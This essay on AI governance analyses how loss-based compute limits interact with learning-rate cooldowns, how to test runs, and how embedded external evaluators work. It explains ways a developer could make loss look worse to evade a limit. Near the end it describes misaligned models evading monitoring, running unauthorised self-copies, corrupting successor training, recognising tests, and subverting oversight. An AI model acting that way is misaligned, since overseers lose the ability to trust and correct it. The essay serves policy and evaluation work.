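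Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability score taken after post-training, tests of how well models can evade safety monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI contributes to the pace of AI research. To measure the capability score partway through a run, a company would first need to do some post-training, and probably also a cooldown or checkpoint averaging.

### Making the number look worse

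A limit on loss gives developers a reason to report a high loss. According to oaoage, Kaplan's second drawback is that changes to the training setup or the evaluation format can change the loss. A company could therefore raise the loss without weakening the model.

In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch something so obvious but worry about subtler cases, such as an odd tokenizer, a training objective other than predicting the next token, or training data that raises the loss in a way that is hard to undo.

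An easier way to stay above a loss limit is to skip the learning-rate cooldown, which a company might do without intending to evade the limit. Its model would have a higher loss, but earlier experiments suggest that it might lose little or no skill. In Ant Group's WSM experiment, the averaged model had a higher loss than the cooled one but better test scores, so a limit set between the two losses would have ruled out the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. The uncooled models in the Tohoku experiments also performed better after fine-tuning, though they were far smaller than frontier models.

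Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could give a model they find suspicious an extra training pass to draw out abilities the company had hidden. A cooldown branch would be a natural choice for that pass if the auditors suspect the learning rate, but it would not help if they suspect an unusual tokenizer.

### Which checkpoint the published losses describe

In a note to his chart, Kaplan says that Anthropic measured some of its older models on near-final checkpoints. Measuring an older model before its cooldown had finished would inflate its loss and make later progress look slightly faster than it was. The size of this error depends on how much of the cooldown remained. With a tenth of a linear cooldown to zero left, the learning rate would be at a tenth of its peak and, in the river-valley account, about nine tenths of the excess loss would be gone, but nearly all of it would remain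 if the cooldown had barely begun.

OpenAI's figures are for base models, which suggests that any cooldown had ended before measurement, though "base model" doesn't specify a precise point in a schedule. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki himself raises, none of them about the learning rate: losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't translate into specific abilities, they leave out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach.

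This omission may be harmless in a chart of finished models, but a limit has to apply while a run is still going, and most of a WSD run consists of raw checkpoints.

### A worked example with a limit of 0.70

Suppose companies have agreed that no model may reach a loss below 0.70. A developer's raw checkpoint has a loss of 0.72, but a branch cooled from it over 10,000 steps reaches 0.69. All the numbers here are invented, and the other rows in the table are rough estimates of what different measuring rules would give for the same checkpoint.

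| What the rule measures | Loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Raw checkpoint | 0.720 | Within the limit |
| Branch cooled over 1,000 steps | 0.708 | Within the limit |
| Branch cooled over 10,000 steps | 0.690 | Breaks the limit |
| Branch cooled over 10,000 steps on data with little code | 0.705 | Within the limit |

The second row uses Tissue and colleagues' formula for predicting a cooldown's loss, with their λ of 0.999, and ignores the small benefit of the extra training data. Under these assumptions, a 1,000-step cooldown gives about 41 per cent of the loss reduction from a 10,000-step one, and the conclusion changes at roughly 2,200 steps. The real threshold could be far from 2,200 because that λ was chosen by hand.

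At the pace that Cotra and colleagues measured for 2026, a difference of only 0.03 equals about ten weeks of OpenAI's progress, compared with sixteen months at the earlier pace.

The gap could be smaller than 0.03. In the earlier worked example, a 20 per cent cooldown lowered the loss by about 2.4 per cent. The same percentage reduction here would lower the loss from 0.72 to 0.703, which is within the limit. Code also contains many tokens that a model can predict almost with certainty, and Wen and colleagues' toy experiment suggests that a cooldown helps least with those. Only the developer can settle this, by cooling a copy of the model and measuring its loss on the agreed test set.

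### What the rule would have to fix

The simplest rule would apply the limit to raw checkpoints and set it a little higher, say at 0.73, to allow for the missing cooldown. This works only if the learning rate stays the same. In the river-valley account, the excess loss is proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the rate would raise the excess from 0.03 to 0.06. The raw checkpoint would then be at about 0.75, although a cooled copy would still reach about 0.69.

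It seems better to judge the run by a standardized cooldown branch. The rule would have to specify the cooldown's length, preferably in steps, since the EPFL results suggest that steps matter more than tokens. It would also have to specify the final learning rate, because stopping at a tenth of the peak would leave about a tenth of the gap, or 0.003. The exact shape of the decline matters less, as long as it works well and stays the same from test to test.

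The cooldown's training data is harder to standardise. OpenAI's test set consists of code, so a cooldown on a mixture rich in code will lower the measured loss more than a cooldown on ordinary web text. A rule could require either the main run's data mixture or the one planned for the end of training. Developers would probably prefer the first, but an auditor worried about danger would prefer the second because it would produce a model closer to the finished one.

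If the agreement forbids training any model below a loss of 0.70, a developer may break it by running the test branch. The rule would need an exception for test copies, with conditions on who may use them, how the developer secures them and when it deletes them. Deleting the branch would not remove the risk entirely, because a thief who took the raw checkpoint could repeat the cooldown.

### When to test

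A developer can keep to such a limit without cooling a branch every week by using the raw loss to decide when the next branch is due. Suppose the limit is 0.70, an early branch showed that cooling lowers the loss by 0.03, and the developer wants a margin of 0.01 for error. The next branch is then due when the raw loss falls to 0.74. If the raw loss is falling by 0.01 per trillion tokens, a cooled copy would reach the limit one trillion tokens later, when the raw loss is 0.73. A developer who waited for the raw loss to reach 0.70 would notice three trillion tokens too late.

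Safety rules could instead use compute or time to trigger tests, both for hazardous skills and for loss. Compute is easy to record, but better algorithms make it a poor guide to skill. Faisal reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, far less than outsiders had assumed. A compute threshold could therefore trigger tests too late in an efficient run.

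Fixed test intervals have a similar weakness when progress speeds up. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.011 in six months. At the 2026 pace, it falls by 0.078 in the same time, more than twice the difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. A six-month interval that was once cautious would now allow large changes between tests.

Neither kind of trigger determines which copy of the model to test. If a rule requires a test after a set amount of compute, one company can still test a raw checkpoint while another tests a cooled and fine-tuned branch. For hazardous skills, the rule would also have to cover the late training data and the post-training, which can change a score by more than the cooldown does.

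### Testing before the final checkpoint

Outside evaluators have usually received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while staff use a model internally, often long before release. A misaligned model might run unauthorised copies of itself inside the developer's company or try to corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo adds that recent incidents, such as the one involving Hugging Face, arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught them.

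Apollo also raises problems other than the choice of checkpoint. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and its response to warning signs, which no test of the weights can measure, and models may recognise that they are being tested. Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can get model checkpoints, source code and training data, and talk with researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

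Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their own oversight during training, evaluation and internal use. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. METR will sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and look for misaligned behaviour that the company's own tests missed.

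OpenAI describes these first assessments as focused on alignment and safeguards, not on hazardous knowledge. A checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run comes after pretraining, so testing it can't provide the early measurement that a cooldown branch is meant to give. To run a cooldown branch, evaluators would need a checkpoint from the stable phase with its optimizer state, the training code and the data planned for the end of the run. They would also need compute for the cooldown, which for one LLM-jp-4 branch was about 2 per cent of the compute used for pretraining.
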